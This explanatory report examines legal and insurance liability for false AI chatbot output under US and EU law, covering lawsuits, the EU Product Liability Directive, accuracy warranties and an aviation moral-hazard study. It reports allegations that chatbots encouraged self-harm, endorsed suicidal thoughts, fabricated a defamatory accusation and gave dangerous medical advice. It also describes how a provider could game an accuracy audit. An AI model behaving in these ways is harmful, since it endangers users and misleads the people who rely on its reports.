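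US courts are much less willing to enforce disclaimers when a product injures someone. Under section 18 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law that courts often follow, disclaimers and waivers "do not bar or reduce otherwise valid products liability claims" for harm to people from new products. The rule goes back to a 1960 case, *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors*, in which the steering of a new Plymouth failed and the court invalidated a contract clause disclaiming liability for injuries.

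This protection has limits. Courts commonly uphold waivers of negligence claims for risky recreation such as skydiving, and a developer might argue for the same treatment. The comparison is weak for someone who asks about a medicine, since that person is not seeking out danger for fun. Section 18 also requires the victim to have an "otherwise valid" claim, so it may not help if an AI model is a service or a form of speech rather than a product.

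Courts have not settled whether AI developers' liability disclaimers hold up. *Raine v. OpenAI*, an account by the law firm Tyson & Mendes, describes the lawsuit over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine as apparently the first to test whether a chatbot can count as a consumer product. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to harm himself. *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, by the law firm Leake & Andersson, calls the future of such claims uncertain.

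More lawsuits have followed. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026). The plaintiffs allege psychological harm from a chatbot that reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In coordinating the cases, the court did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

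Most of these allegations concern dangerous conversations more than false statements of fact, but two other suits involve false output more directly. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a July 2026 claim that inaccurate medical advice led a man to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports an October claim by parents who say ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to reduce the anti-seizure medication keeping her alive.

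OpenAI has already used its terms in one of the injury cases, as evidence of misuse rather than as a waiver. Lawler reports in *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT* that the company's response to the Raine family blamed the death on "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of ChatGPT. The filing cited a rule against use by teenagers without a parent's or guardian's consent. A rule about permitted use may help a developer even where a waiver would be void, because it supports an argument that the user caused the harm. If courts accept that argument, developers can reduce their expected damages by banning a risky use in their terms instead of making it safer.

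In another case, a ChatGPT user named Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Lawsuits over the two deaths allege that ChatGPT played a part. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the federal suit while state litigation continued. He reasoned that the two deaths did not necessarily have the same cause, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. OpenAI could try to use its terms against Soelberg's estate, but his agreement to them could not waive the rights of his mother, a third party. The ruling was about whether the two cases could run at once and did not settle whether the terms are valid.

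Developers rely on other defenses when third parties sue them. A woman is suing OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack.

### Walters v. OpenAI

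A warning cannot take away a third party's rights by contract, but it can still defeat that party's claim. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia after ChatGPT falsely stated that someone had accused him of embezzlement. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarize a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. Tedone (2026) recounts in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that ChatGPT failed several times and then invented the allegation.

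The court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial, for three independent reasons. The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken ChatGPT's output as fact without checking it. Riehl knew that ChatGPT sometimes made things up, had seen repeated warnings and knew that its information predated the lawsuit. Within 90 minutes he had established that the accusation was false. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a law firm's summary, also links the result to the warnings and to Riehl's disbelief.

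The second reason was that Walters had not shown enough fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would make mistakes. The court replied that this would amount to strict liability, because OpenAI would be liable for the model's errors simply by operating it, however careful it was. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and he did not rebut testimony from OpenAI's expert that the company's efforts to avoid such errors were "industry-leading".

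The third reason was that Walters admitted he had suffered no actual damage. He also couldn't claim punitive damages, because he had not first asked OpenAI for a retraction.

The first two reasons give developers different incentives. If a warning is enough to show that nobody should have believed a false accusation, a developer can avoid liability with a line of text below the chat window. The negligence standard gives developers a reason to work on accuracy, since OpenAI's efforts were part of its defense, but only up to the usual standard in the industry. The law professor Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, observes that OpenAI is so large that it essentially sets this standard, while smaller developers may struggle to meet it. He also thinks the case was too weak to teach much about when developers are liable.

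A stronger case might end differently. Suppose an employer asks a chatbot about a job applicant, believes its false claim that the applicant was convicted of fraud, and hires someone else. The first and third reasons would be much harder to apply, because the employer believed the claim and the applicant lost a salary. The applicant would still have to prove negligence. Courts elsewhere have already been less favorable to developers. For example, a German court held Google liable for false AI Overviews.

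### Moffatt v. Air Canada

When a business puts a chatbot on its own website, its customers can usually sue that business without involving the developer. In November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline refused to refund the difference because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

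In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case in British Columbia, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy. Air Canada said Moffatt could have found it there, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Unlike Riehl, who had reasons to distrust what he read, Moffatt was asking a company about its own prices.

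The decision does not settle whether a disclaimer would have protected Air Canada. It referred to terms in its tariff, the document that sets its conditions of carriage, but never produced the relevant part. The tribunal therefore found that the airline had not proved any contractual defense.

A deployer, meaning a business that offers an AI system to its own customers, may want to recover such losses from the developer. Suppose a chatbot gives the same wrong answer to 5,000 passengers, costing the airline C$650 per passenger, or C$3.25 million. If the airline pays the developer C$400,000 a year and their contract caps the developer's liability at that amount, the airline can recover at most about 12% of its loss. Moffatt's victory gives the airline a strong reason to test its chatbot, but the developer has a reason to improve the model mainly if the airline demands a better one or takes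 its business elsewhere.

### The European Union's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, removes some of this uncertainty. It applies to products first supplied after 8 December 2026 and expressly includes software. A manufacturer must compensate people for certain kinds of harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. Under Article 15, a contract cannot limit or exclude this liability to the injured person. The $100 minimum cap in OpenAI's terms for users elsewhere would therefore not limit such a claim. Free users have the same rights as paying ones if the developer supplies the service commercially.

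The directive covers:

- death and physical injury, as well as medically recognized psychological harm
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use for work

Only individuals can claim as injured persons. They can recover financial losses from covered harm, such as wages lost while in hospital, but not money they lose without such harm. A homeowner who pays a fine because of a false answer about permits has no claim under the directive, but a neighbor whose private wall is damaged by the demolition may have one.

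ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a French report on AI agents, draws the same distinction: a company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. According to the report, JPMorgan makes the client bear losses from its agent.

This gap affects which errors a developer has reason to prevent. Suppose false answers cost European consumers €10 million a year, of which €8 million is purely financial, €1.5 million comes from injuries and €0.5 million from damage to private property. Even if everyone with a covered loss claimed and won, the developer would pay only €2 million. The directive would therefore give the developer a reason to improve answers about drug doses but not about tax.

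### Is a false answer a defective product?

Even someone injured because of an AI system's false answer may have trouble claiming under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). Its recitals, the explanatory notes before the legal rules, state that AI systems count as software, including those used through the cloud, and that their developers count as manufacturers. But they also state that information is not a product, so the rules should not apply to the content of media files or e-books.

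A developer could argue that a chatbot's answer about a poisonous berry is information rather than a product, like a mistake in a printed plant guide. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice decided that bad health advice in a newspaper did not make the newspaper a defective product. The injured user could reply that the software produced the advice by running, and that the directive treats software as a product because its execution can cause harm. An agent that changes the setting on a medical device is an easier case, because the software itself acts. Courts have not yet decided how far the exception for information extends to chatbots.

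If the directive applies, warnings offer developers less protection than they did in *Walters*. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect, and under the recitals a warning is not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe. Courts also consider foreseeable misuse when deciding whether a product is defective, which weakens the kind of defense OpenAI raised against the Raine family. A court may still reduce compensation if the injured person was at fault, so someone who ignored an obvious warning could receive less, which gives users some reason to check a model's output.

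The directive also makes claims easier to prove. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant documents, and if the developer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. A claimant who faces excessive technical difficulties needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. According to the recitals, someone suing over an AI system shouldn't have to explain how the system works internally.

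Developers have a defense if scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defense may be hard to use for false output, since a developer that warns every user about mistakes can hardly claim that nobody knew of them. The developer might still argue that a particular failure was undiscoverable.

While a developer controls a product, it also remains responsible for defects in its software updates and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. This gives it a continuing reason to keep a model safe.

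### Gaps in timing and between businesses

Models released before 9 December remain under the old rules rather than the directive unless a substantial modification makes them new products. Developers replace their main models every few months, so most users will probably move to covered ones fairly soon.

Each of the 27 member states must also pass its own law. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), an update by the law firm Reed Smith, found that less than four months before the deadline only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, while twelve others had prepared drafts. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported on 4 December that the Austrian government had still not put a bill before parliament. Until a country passes its law, an injured person there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, although courts must interpret existing national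 law in line with it where they can.

Article 15 protects the injured person but not the businesses in the supply chain. If a company builds a health app on someone else's model and the app injures a user, the user can sue the company and may also be able to sue the developer of the defective component. If the company pays, it can try to recover the money from the developer under national law. The directive expressly allows small software suppliers to contract out of such claims in some cases. Larger developers may try to rely on their ordinary liability caps, which could leave the app company bearing any loss above the cap, even though those caps are void against the user.

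### Unfair terms and Italy's warnings

European consumers with purely financial losses have to rely on other laws. Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense. The directive's examples of potentially unfair terms include those that inappropriately limit a consumer's rights when a seller performs badly. A consumer could use this rule to challenge a liability cap of a few hundred euros, but would still have to show that the developer broke the contract or a legal duty, which is difficult when the developer promised so little.

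Regulators can act before anyone suffers a loss. In June 2025 the Italian competition authority, the AGCM, began investigating whether the Chinese developer DeepSeek had failed to warn users about false output. Until then, DeepSeek had shown only a generic notice, according to GALA's legal blog post *Transparency of Information and Generative Artificial Intelligence*. The authority closed the case in December in return for binding commitments, according to Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments to warn of AI 'hallucination'* (2026).

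The AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on "hallucination" risks* (2026) describes similar commitments from Mistral and the company behind NOVA AI, an app that gives access to several chatbots. All three companies agreed to put permanent warnings in Italian below the chat window and to tell people about the risk before they register or pay. The authority did not find that any had broken the law.

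These commitments could have mixed effects on accuracy. Earlier warnings help people decide which answers to check, but a notice that any answer may be wrong does not help them choose the more accurate of two models. The notices could also help developers in court, as OpenAI's did against Walters. DeepSeek also committed to investing in technology that reduces hallucinations, but the authority's announcement gives no budget or target error rate.

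### Bills in Washington and Brussels

The AI LEAD Act would settle some of the American questions by statute. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products, according to Hawley's office in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. People could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, breaking an express promise, or selling a defective and unreasonably dangerous product.

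The bill would also restrict unconscionable liability waivers, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *AI LEAD Act*. The right to sue over an express promise would add little by itself, because developers promise almost nothing about accuracy and could respond by promising even less. The claims for careless design and dangerous products matter more because they don't depend on what a developer promises.

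The AI LEAD Act is not law. Two more senators joined as sponsors in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk. The *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list published by the law firm Steptoe, included only one enacted law as of August, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025. The AI LEAD Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless Congress passes it first.

Other proposals would affect third parties' ability to sue AI developers. In October 2026, Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, proposed the CLAIM Act to make such suits easier (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). It was still a draft at that point, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. In professional services, the RISE Act would instead block claims against developers that meet its disclosure conditions.

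Senate negotiators were discussing a broader bill in September that would impose a "duty of care" on developers. It concerns "catastrophic risks" (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*), so it might do little about ordinary false answers. It could still matter to people with legal claims over such answers, because the draft would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). President Trump suggested that he would not sign new AI rules, according to 凤凰网's *美参议院酝酿AI监管立法* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report.

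The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for its return, while a leading center-right member argued that the existing AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

### Which disclaimers bind which claimants

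The table gives the likely legal position in December 2026. The European column applies only if the model falls under the new directive and the country has put the directive into national law.

| Claimant | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Business customer with a financial loss | Usually bound, unless the clause is unconscionable | Usually bound, subject to national contract law; no claim under the directive |
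| Consumer with a financial loss | Often bound, unless the clause is unconscionable or breaks a consumer-protection law | Not bound by unfair terms, but needs a claim outside the directive |
| Consumer with a physical injury | Generally not bound if the model counts as a product, which is unsettled | Not bound, but a court may treat a false answer as information and not as a defective product |
| Third party | Not bound, but a warning may defeat a defamation claim | Not bound; the directive covers injury and damage to private property, while lost money or reputation needs another claim |

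## Whether accuracy can be promised and insured

Developers could choose to pay for false answers even where the law doesn't require them to, as several do for copyright claims. Stanford Law School's *Fixing the Galactic Disclaimer Problem in AI Warranties*, an opinion piece, argues that developers will not offer meaningful warranties unless the law requires them. Yet some companies already guarantee the accuracy of the AI they sell and insure the payouts, mostly for narrow tasks with measurable results.

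### Why developers cover copyright but not false answers

A copyright indemnity is easier to administer than a promise of accuracy. The developer pays only after an outsider makes a claim, and a court or a settlement fixes the amount. If a customer says that a false sales figure cost it $40,000, the developer has to find out whether the figure was wrong, whether anyone relied on it and what loss followed. Customers miss many other errors.

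This explains why developers don't pay for customers' own losses, but not why they don't defend customers against claims over false output. A tribunal decided Moffatt's claim against Air Canada, just as a court would decide a publisher's claim, so a developer could promise to defend the airline on terms similar to those for publishers' claims.

Copyright risk is no easier to predict. In *Insuring Generative AI*, a white paper from the GPT-4 era, the reinsurer Munich Re, which insures AI performance, considered it harder to evaluate than hallucination. Courts had not settled how fair use applied or how similar an output had to be to infringe.

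A developer also often cannot see how much depends on an answer. This problem is milder for copyright. A copied photograph might appear in a school newsletter or a national advertising campaign, but US law offers owners a fixed range of damages, which Munich Re puts at up to $150,000 for each willful infringement. Owners can claim their actual losses instead, so their claims can exceed that amount. No similar range exists for a false engineering calculation. Still, a developer could cap its exposure, as Adobe does for copyright, so hidden uses are a better reason to set a low cap on accuracy cover than to offer none.

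One fault in a model can also harm many customers at once. Suppose 10,000 customers each have a 1% chance a year of losing $5,000 to a false answer. If the losses are independent, about 100 customers lose money each year, for a total near $500,000. If one fault causes all the losses, the total is zero in 99 years out of 100, on average, and $50 million in the other. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this dependence on a few models the clearest new problem for AI insurers.

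Many copyright claims can also arise at once. A model that has memorized a popular book may repeat it to thousands of customers, and a ruling that the model itself infringes could expose all of them to liability. Anthropic and AWS still do not cap their copyright indemnities.

Customers influence errors through their prompts, their data and how carefully they check the output. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes a likely dispute in which the customer blames the developer for harm caused by an AI agent, and the developer replies that the customer set the agent up wrongly. Customers can also cause infringement, but developers deal with that through exclusions in their copyright indemnities, and they could write similar exclusions for accuracy.

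The more persuasive explanation is how often models make mistakes. If a developer's model gives 100 million answers a year and 1% are false, the developer could face a million claims. Paying an average of $5 per claim would cost $5 million, plus the expense of separating real losses from invented ones. The developer might receive only a dozen copyright claims against customers. Defending those customers may also add little to its legal work, since copyright owners already sue developers directly.

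### Accuracy guarantees on sale

Munich Re has insured performance guarantees since 2018, through a product now called aiSure. A company guarantees its customers a level of accuracy, and Munich Re covers the compensation if the AI falls short. According to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, customers don't have to prove legal liability to get paid.

Mosaic, a Bermuda-based insurer, sells cover of up to €15 million with aiSure. The contract sets the accuracy target that the model must meet. The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* gives the examples of valuing a property within 10% of its sale price and detecting 98% of fraudulent transactions. Mosaic requires past data comparing the model's predictions with what happened.

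The customers listed on Munich Re's *aiSure* page fit this approach. One of them, Barkr, values luxury goods offered as loan collateral and pays the difference if its valuation is wrong. A later sale can reveal such an error, but most chatbot answers are never tested in a similar way.

To insure generative AI, Munich Re asks in its white paper for a single task, limits on what users can enter, a clear definition of a false answer, and tests on a representative sample. If the product runs on another developer's model, Munich Re can pause the cover, change the target or charge more when that model gets worse. A customer could lose protection just when an update makes errors more common.

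Armilla, a Canadian-founded specialist in AI insurance, has sold a warranty with a much lower limit. The sample terms in One80 Intermediaries' *AI Software Performance Warranty* (2024) capped recovery at a year's cost of the model. The premium was 3% to 5% of the subscription, and an assessment cost $10,000 to $20,000, which several customers could share. A customer paying $100,000 a year for the model would pay a premium of $3,000 to $5,000 for up to $100,000 of cover. That limit resembles the caps in developers' own contracts, but the warranty pays for poor measured performance without the customer first having to overcome a disclaimer.

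Armilla also sells liability insurance, which covers claims by others for losses caused by an AI system's errors. Armilla's *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* explains that, when the cover launched, one mistake was not enough to trigger it, but a fall in a chatbot's accuracy from 95% to 85% could be. On that logic, a chatbot that started at 85% and stayed there would not trigger the cover. A 2023 presentation published by the Casualty Actuarial Society similarly describes AI model insurance as cover for errors above the expected rate, which leaves the customer to bear the losses from expected errors.

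The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, combines insurance with its own safety standard, AIUC-1, and independent audits. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC's prices would reflect how safe a system is. The standard requires outside experts to test for hallucinations at least every three months, according to myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*. The voice-AI company ElevenLabs announced that it was the first to have a policy backed by AIUC-1 for its voice agents.

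| Cover | Trigger | Limit | Conditions and exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| aiSure through Mosaic | AI misses the accuracy target in the seller's guarantee | €15 million | Past predictions and outcomes |
| Armilla warranty (2024 sample) | AI performs below the level in Armilla's assessment | One year's cost of the model | Excludes untested uses, outages, cyberattacks and model changes that alter performance |
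| Armilla liability policy | Others claim losses from AI errors or output | $25 million in total, $5 million per model | Deductible; technical review of each system |
| AIUC policy | AI agent causes harm | $50 million | Audit against AIUC-1 |

Armilla's liability limits come from its *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance*, and the AIUC limit comes from Leung and colleagues. Policies may differ from what insurers advertise.

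Demand for these guarantees may be growing. Armilla's *AI Insurance* (2026) reports that Fortune 1000 companies now routinely ask AI suppliers to indemnify them for inaccurate output and guarantee performance in writing. Armilla profits from such requests, so its account may overstate how common they are. Its examples are young companies that need to win a large customer, and they have less power than OpenAI or Google to insist on their own terms.

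Sellers can also offer service credits, which reduce a customer's bill when the service misses an agreed level of performance. Software companies commonly give them for downtime, but a service can be online all month and still give false answers. Armilla also sells insurance for service-level promises about output.

Outcome-based pricing goes further by charging only for successful results. Suppose a company charges a client $1 for each customer complaint its chatbot resolves. If the chatbot handles 100,000 complaints, raising its success rate from 80% to 81% earns the company another $1,000. But if "resolved" means that the customer stopped writing, the company earns $1 for a convincing false answer, just as it does for a correct one. The company also loses only $1 in revenue on a failure that might cost its client $500.

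### Exclusions from ordinary insurance

Most older business insurance policies do not mention AI, so it is often unclear whether they cover its errors. Insurers have begun to remove that uncertainty by excluding AI. Verisk, which writes standard forms for US insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI (CG 40 47, CG 40 48 and CG 35 08) in January 2026. Their definition of generative AI covers trained systems that can create text, images, audio, video or code, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

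The law firm Fenwick explains that the new general liability exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising from generative AI. Personal injury here can include defamation, so the exclusion matters if a chatbot falsely accuses a restaurant of poisoning its guests. It matters less if a chatbot gives a false tax answer, because general liability policies usually don't cover purely financial losses. An exclusion filed by the insurer W. R. Berkley is more relevant to the tax answer because, as Leung and colleagues report, it extends to errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes.

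It is not yet clear how many customers have lost cover. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (July 2026) reported that filings for AI exclusions were increasing, but that their use might not be known until policies came up for renewal. Even Armilla, which benefits when other insurers withdraw, says in *Protecting AI Pioneers with Affirmative Insurance* that most exclusions are not yet in force.

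Insurance exclusions could strengthen the incentive for accuracy. An accounting firm whose policy no longer covers AI errors has more reason to check for them and to pay for a better model. But the firm might also stop using AI for valuable work. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, raises this concern.

### A warranty for reading invoices

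A developer could avoid many of these difficulties by promising accuracy on one task. Suppose it charges a wholesaler $10,000 a month to extract the supplier, date, invoice number and total from 10,000 invoices. An invoice counts as correct only if all four match the document. Each wrong invoice costs the wholesaler $50 on average.

The developer guarantees that 98% of invoices will be correct. At the end of each month, an independent auditor draws 1,000 invoices at random from those the developer has already returned. Two people read each one without seeing the model's answer, and a third settles any disagreement. At 50 cents per reading, the first two readings cost $1,000 a month.

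The guarantee allows 20 wrong invoices in the sample. The developer refunds $500 for each one beyond that, up to the full $10,000 monthly fee. A gradual refund works better than an all-or-nothing one because samples vary by chance. A model that is right exactly 98% of the time would have more than 20 errors in about 44% of samples, and refunding the whole fee each time would be harsh.

| True accuracy | Wholesaler's monthly loss from errors | Average monthly refund | Developer's saving from the last point of accuracy |
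|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $25,000 | $9,900 | – |
| 96% | $20,000 | $8,800 | $1,100 |
| 97% | $15,000 | $5,000 | $3,800 |
| 98% | $10,000 | $900 | $4,100 |
| 99% | $5,000 | About $1 | $900 |

The developer gains nothing from any of these improvements if there is no warranty and the wholesaler can't see accuracy. Under the warranty, raising accuracy from 97% to 98% saves the developer $4,100 a month in refunds, or 82% of the $5,000 it saves the wholesaler. If that improvement costs $3,000 a month, the developer now makes it.

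The incentive is much weaker elsewhere. Going from 98% to 99% saves the wholesaler another $5,000 but the developer only $900. Because of the cap, a developer at 95% gains little from improving by a single point. It would need to plan a larger improvement, such as reaching 98%, which would save it $9,000 a month.

The wholesaler still has good reason to check important invoices, because the refund depends on how many errors the model makes in the sample, not on how much the wholesaler loses. Catching an error therefore does not reduce the refund. A promise to reimburse actual losses would weaken the incentive to check, as the theory of partial warranties predicts.

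### How each side could game it

If the developer knew which 1,000 invoices the auditor would read, it could pay staff to correct those and leave the other 9,000 uncorrected. Drawing the sample after the developer has returned its results prevents this.

The developer could also raise measured accuracy by declining difficult invoices. Suppose its model gets 300 of the 10,000 wrong, then starts returning 200 as "unreadable", half of which it would have got wrong. Now 200 of the remaining 9,800 are wrong, so measured accuracy rises from 97% to almost 98% and the average refund falls from $5,000 to about $1,000, but the wholesaler has to type in 200 invoices by hand. Some refusals are useful because they show the wholesaler which invoices to check, so the contract could allow the model to refuse 1% of invoices and count any further refusals as errors. Here, that would bring measured accuracy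 back to about 97%.

The warranty also counts a mistake on a $90,000 invoice the same as one on a $30 receipt, so the developer would fix whichever errors were cheapest to fix, even if they mattered least. The auditor could sample large invoices more heavily, or the warranty could set a separate target for them. Neither change would help with contracts or delivery notes, which might get less of the developer's attention because the warranty doesn't cover them.

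The wholesaler can cheat too, by sending blurred phone pictures instead of clean scans. The contract should therefore set a minimum image quality and let the auditor decide which pictures fall below it. The cap also limits what the wholesaler can gain by cheating, since the wholesaler can never get back more than it paid.

### When insurance helps and when it dulls the incentive

The developer of the invoice reader might insure its refunds so that one bad month doesn't wipe out its income. The effect on accuracy depends on how the insurer sets the premium.

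| Arrangement | Monthly cost at 97% accuracy | Monthly cost at 98% accuracy | Saving from the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty without insurance | $5,000 | $900 | $4,100 |
| Full insurance, flat $3,000 premium | $3,000 | $3,000 | $0 |
| Flat $3,000 premium, developer pays 20% of refunds | $4,000 | $3,180 | $820 |
| Full insurance, premium 10% above expected refunds | $5,500 | $990 | $4,510 |

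If the insurer charges a flat premium, the developer no longer gains from the $3,000 fix, so the insurance undoes the warranty's effect. Making the developer pay a fifth of each refund helps, but not enough to make the fix worthwhile, and only a premium that falls as the model becomes more accurate restores the incentive.

Munich Re says that a model's quality and stability determine the premium for insuring it. If the insurer tests the model once a year, a developer that lets accuracy slip pays no higher premium until the next test. Quarterly tests like AIUC's shorten that delay. LawAI, a research institute, lists other tools that insurers use to discourage carelessness, including safety standards, direct monitoring, and refusing to pay when a policyholder breaks the policy's terms.

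An insurer can also help customers who cannot test models themselves. If 100 small firms share a $20,000 assessment, each pays $200 for information that none could afford alone. Firms can compare models' accuracy by their premiums without reading the assessment. If a firm would pay $4,000 a year to insure its use of one model and $9,000 for another, the insurer expects to pay more in claims on the second. The second model's developer then has to improve it or charge less to stay competitive.

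This works only if premiums differ by model. Mosaic says it looks at the model and how its outputs are used rather than the customer's industry, according to Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re*. But CSIS argues that insurers often cannot see which models their customers run, what they use them for or whether the promised controls exist. If an insurer charges every accounting firm the same premium, an insured firm has less reason to pay for accuracy than an uninsured one. The insurer could try to recover its payouts from the model's developer, but it would normally have only the customer's rights, so the disclaimer and cap would limit its claim too.

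Some insurers sell cover so quickly that they may learn little about the systems they insure. Armilla says it prices risk from a technical review of each system and that customers can get cover within 24 hours. A review that short may catch an obviously weak product, but it can hardly measure a small difference in error rates unless the insurer already has good test data.

There is also little evidence about whether current premiums match real risks. Leung and colleagues judge hallucination insurable on all six of their criteria, while CSIS cites a Geneva Association assessment in which generative AI fails three criteria outright. Leung and colleagues treat hallucination separately from the risk that one popular model fails everywhere it is used, which makes hallucination look easier to insure. They also rely on insurers' public statements, and found no published claims data detailed enough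 to show how losses develop. They cite a companion study of 3,054 AI incidents, which found little relation between what insurers covered and what had gone wrong. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, although the study recorded no incidents of it.

Even a well-informed insurer may base premiums on a model's popularity as well as its accuracy. If half the insurer's customers use the same model, a single fault could produce thousands of claims, so the insurer may charge more to cover that model or limit its total payout. A developer that wins customers by making its model more reliable could therefore cause those customers' premiums to rise.

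## How far liability changes what producers do

Supporters and critics of disclaimers both assume that people take more care when failures cost them money. Economists have tested this in industries where liability rose or fell sharply, and found good evidence that buyers respond but mixed evidence on sellers.

### Small planes and their pilots

Before 1994, people hurt when a small American plane crashed could sue its manufacturer no matter how old the plane was. Thousands of planes from the 1930s and 1940s were still flying. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended product liability claims over planes with fewer than 20 seats once the planes were 18 years old. The owners of about two-thirds of small planes lost the right to sue the manufacturer as soon as the law took effect.

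Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the law to measure how liability affects the care that owners and pilots take. When a seller's liability falls, the seller has less reason to be careful and the buyer has more, so accidents could rise or fall. The manufacturers had designed these planes at least 18 years earlier and could do little more to make them safer, so any change in accidents had to come mainly from owners and pilots.

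Helland and Tabarrok compared planes over 18 years old with younger ones, before and after the law. They controlled for each plane's model, year of manufacture and approved uses, and for the ordinary effects of age. Their 2008 draft used a sample of 20,000 of the more than 210,000 planes, with records from 1982 to 2003. Accidents are rare, so half the sample was planes that had been in one, and the analysis weighted the two halves to match the whole fleet.

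The draft estimates that ending manufacturers' liability cut a plane's yearly chance of an accident by about 11%, from 0.74% to 0.66%. The published estimate is 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's 2013 Marginal Revolution blog post, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*. The draft also found a similar drop for planes that turned 18 after 1994, but no drop in a test using an imaginary law passed in 1987. A narrower comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes suggested a fall of about 15%, but chance could explain this.

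The draft's figures on behavior suggest how pilots and owners reduced the risk:

| Behavior | Change after manufacturers' liability ended |
|---|---|
| Planes still in active use | Down about 5% |
| Flying at night | Down 67%, from a low level |
| Planes inspected in the past year | Up 14.5% |
| Share of recorded precautions taken | Up about 10% |

The last two rows come from accidents that investigators blamed entirely on the weather. Sudden bad weather can cause accidents for careful and careless pilots alike, so the pilots in these accidents are more representative of ordinary pilots than those in accidents generally.

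Some of the extra safety came from people flying less, and Helland and Tabarrok could not estimate the value of the flying they gave up. Similarly, an AI user who stops asking medical questions avoids false answers but also misses correct ones.

The effect on serious accidents is less certain. The draft's estimate that the law prevented about 150 accidents and 58 deaths a year assumes that fatal accidents fell as much as others. But in its separate results by severity, only minor accidents fell. According to Tabarrok's post, the published paper found declines in both minor and major accidents that did not involve mechanical failure. Those are the accidents pilots have the most control over.

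This is the best evidence that removing a seller's liability makes buyers more careful, but pilots are unusual buyers. They are trained, they may die if they make a mistake, and their associations had lobbied for the law, so many must have known about it. Helland and Tabarrok warn that aviation is heavily regulated and that its customers have a great deal of safety information. Few ChatGPT users have read the disclaimer, so it gives most of them no reason to check an answer.

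The study also doesn't show whether manufacturers became less careful. They still faced 18 years of liability for every new plane, while an AI developer's disclaimer applies from the first day.

### Fewer new planes

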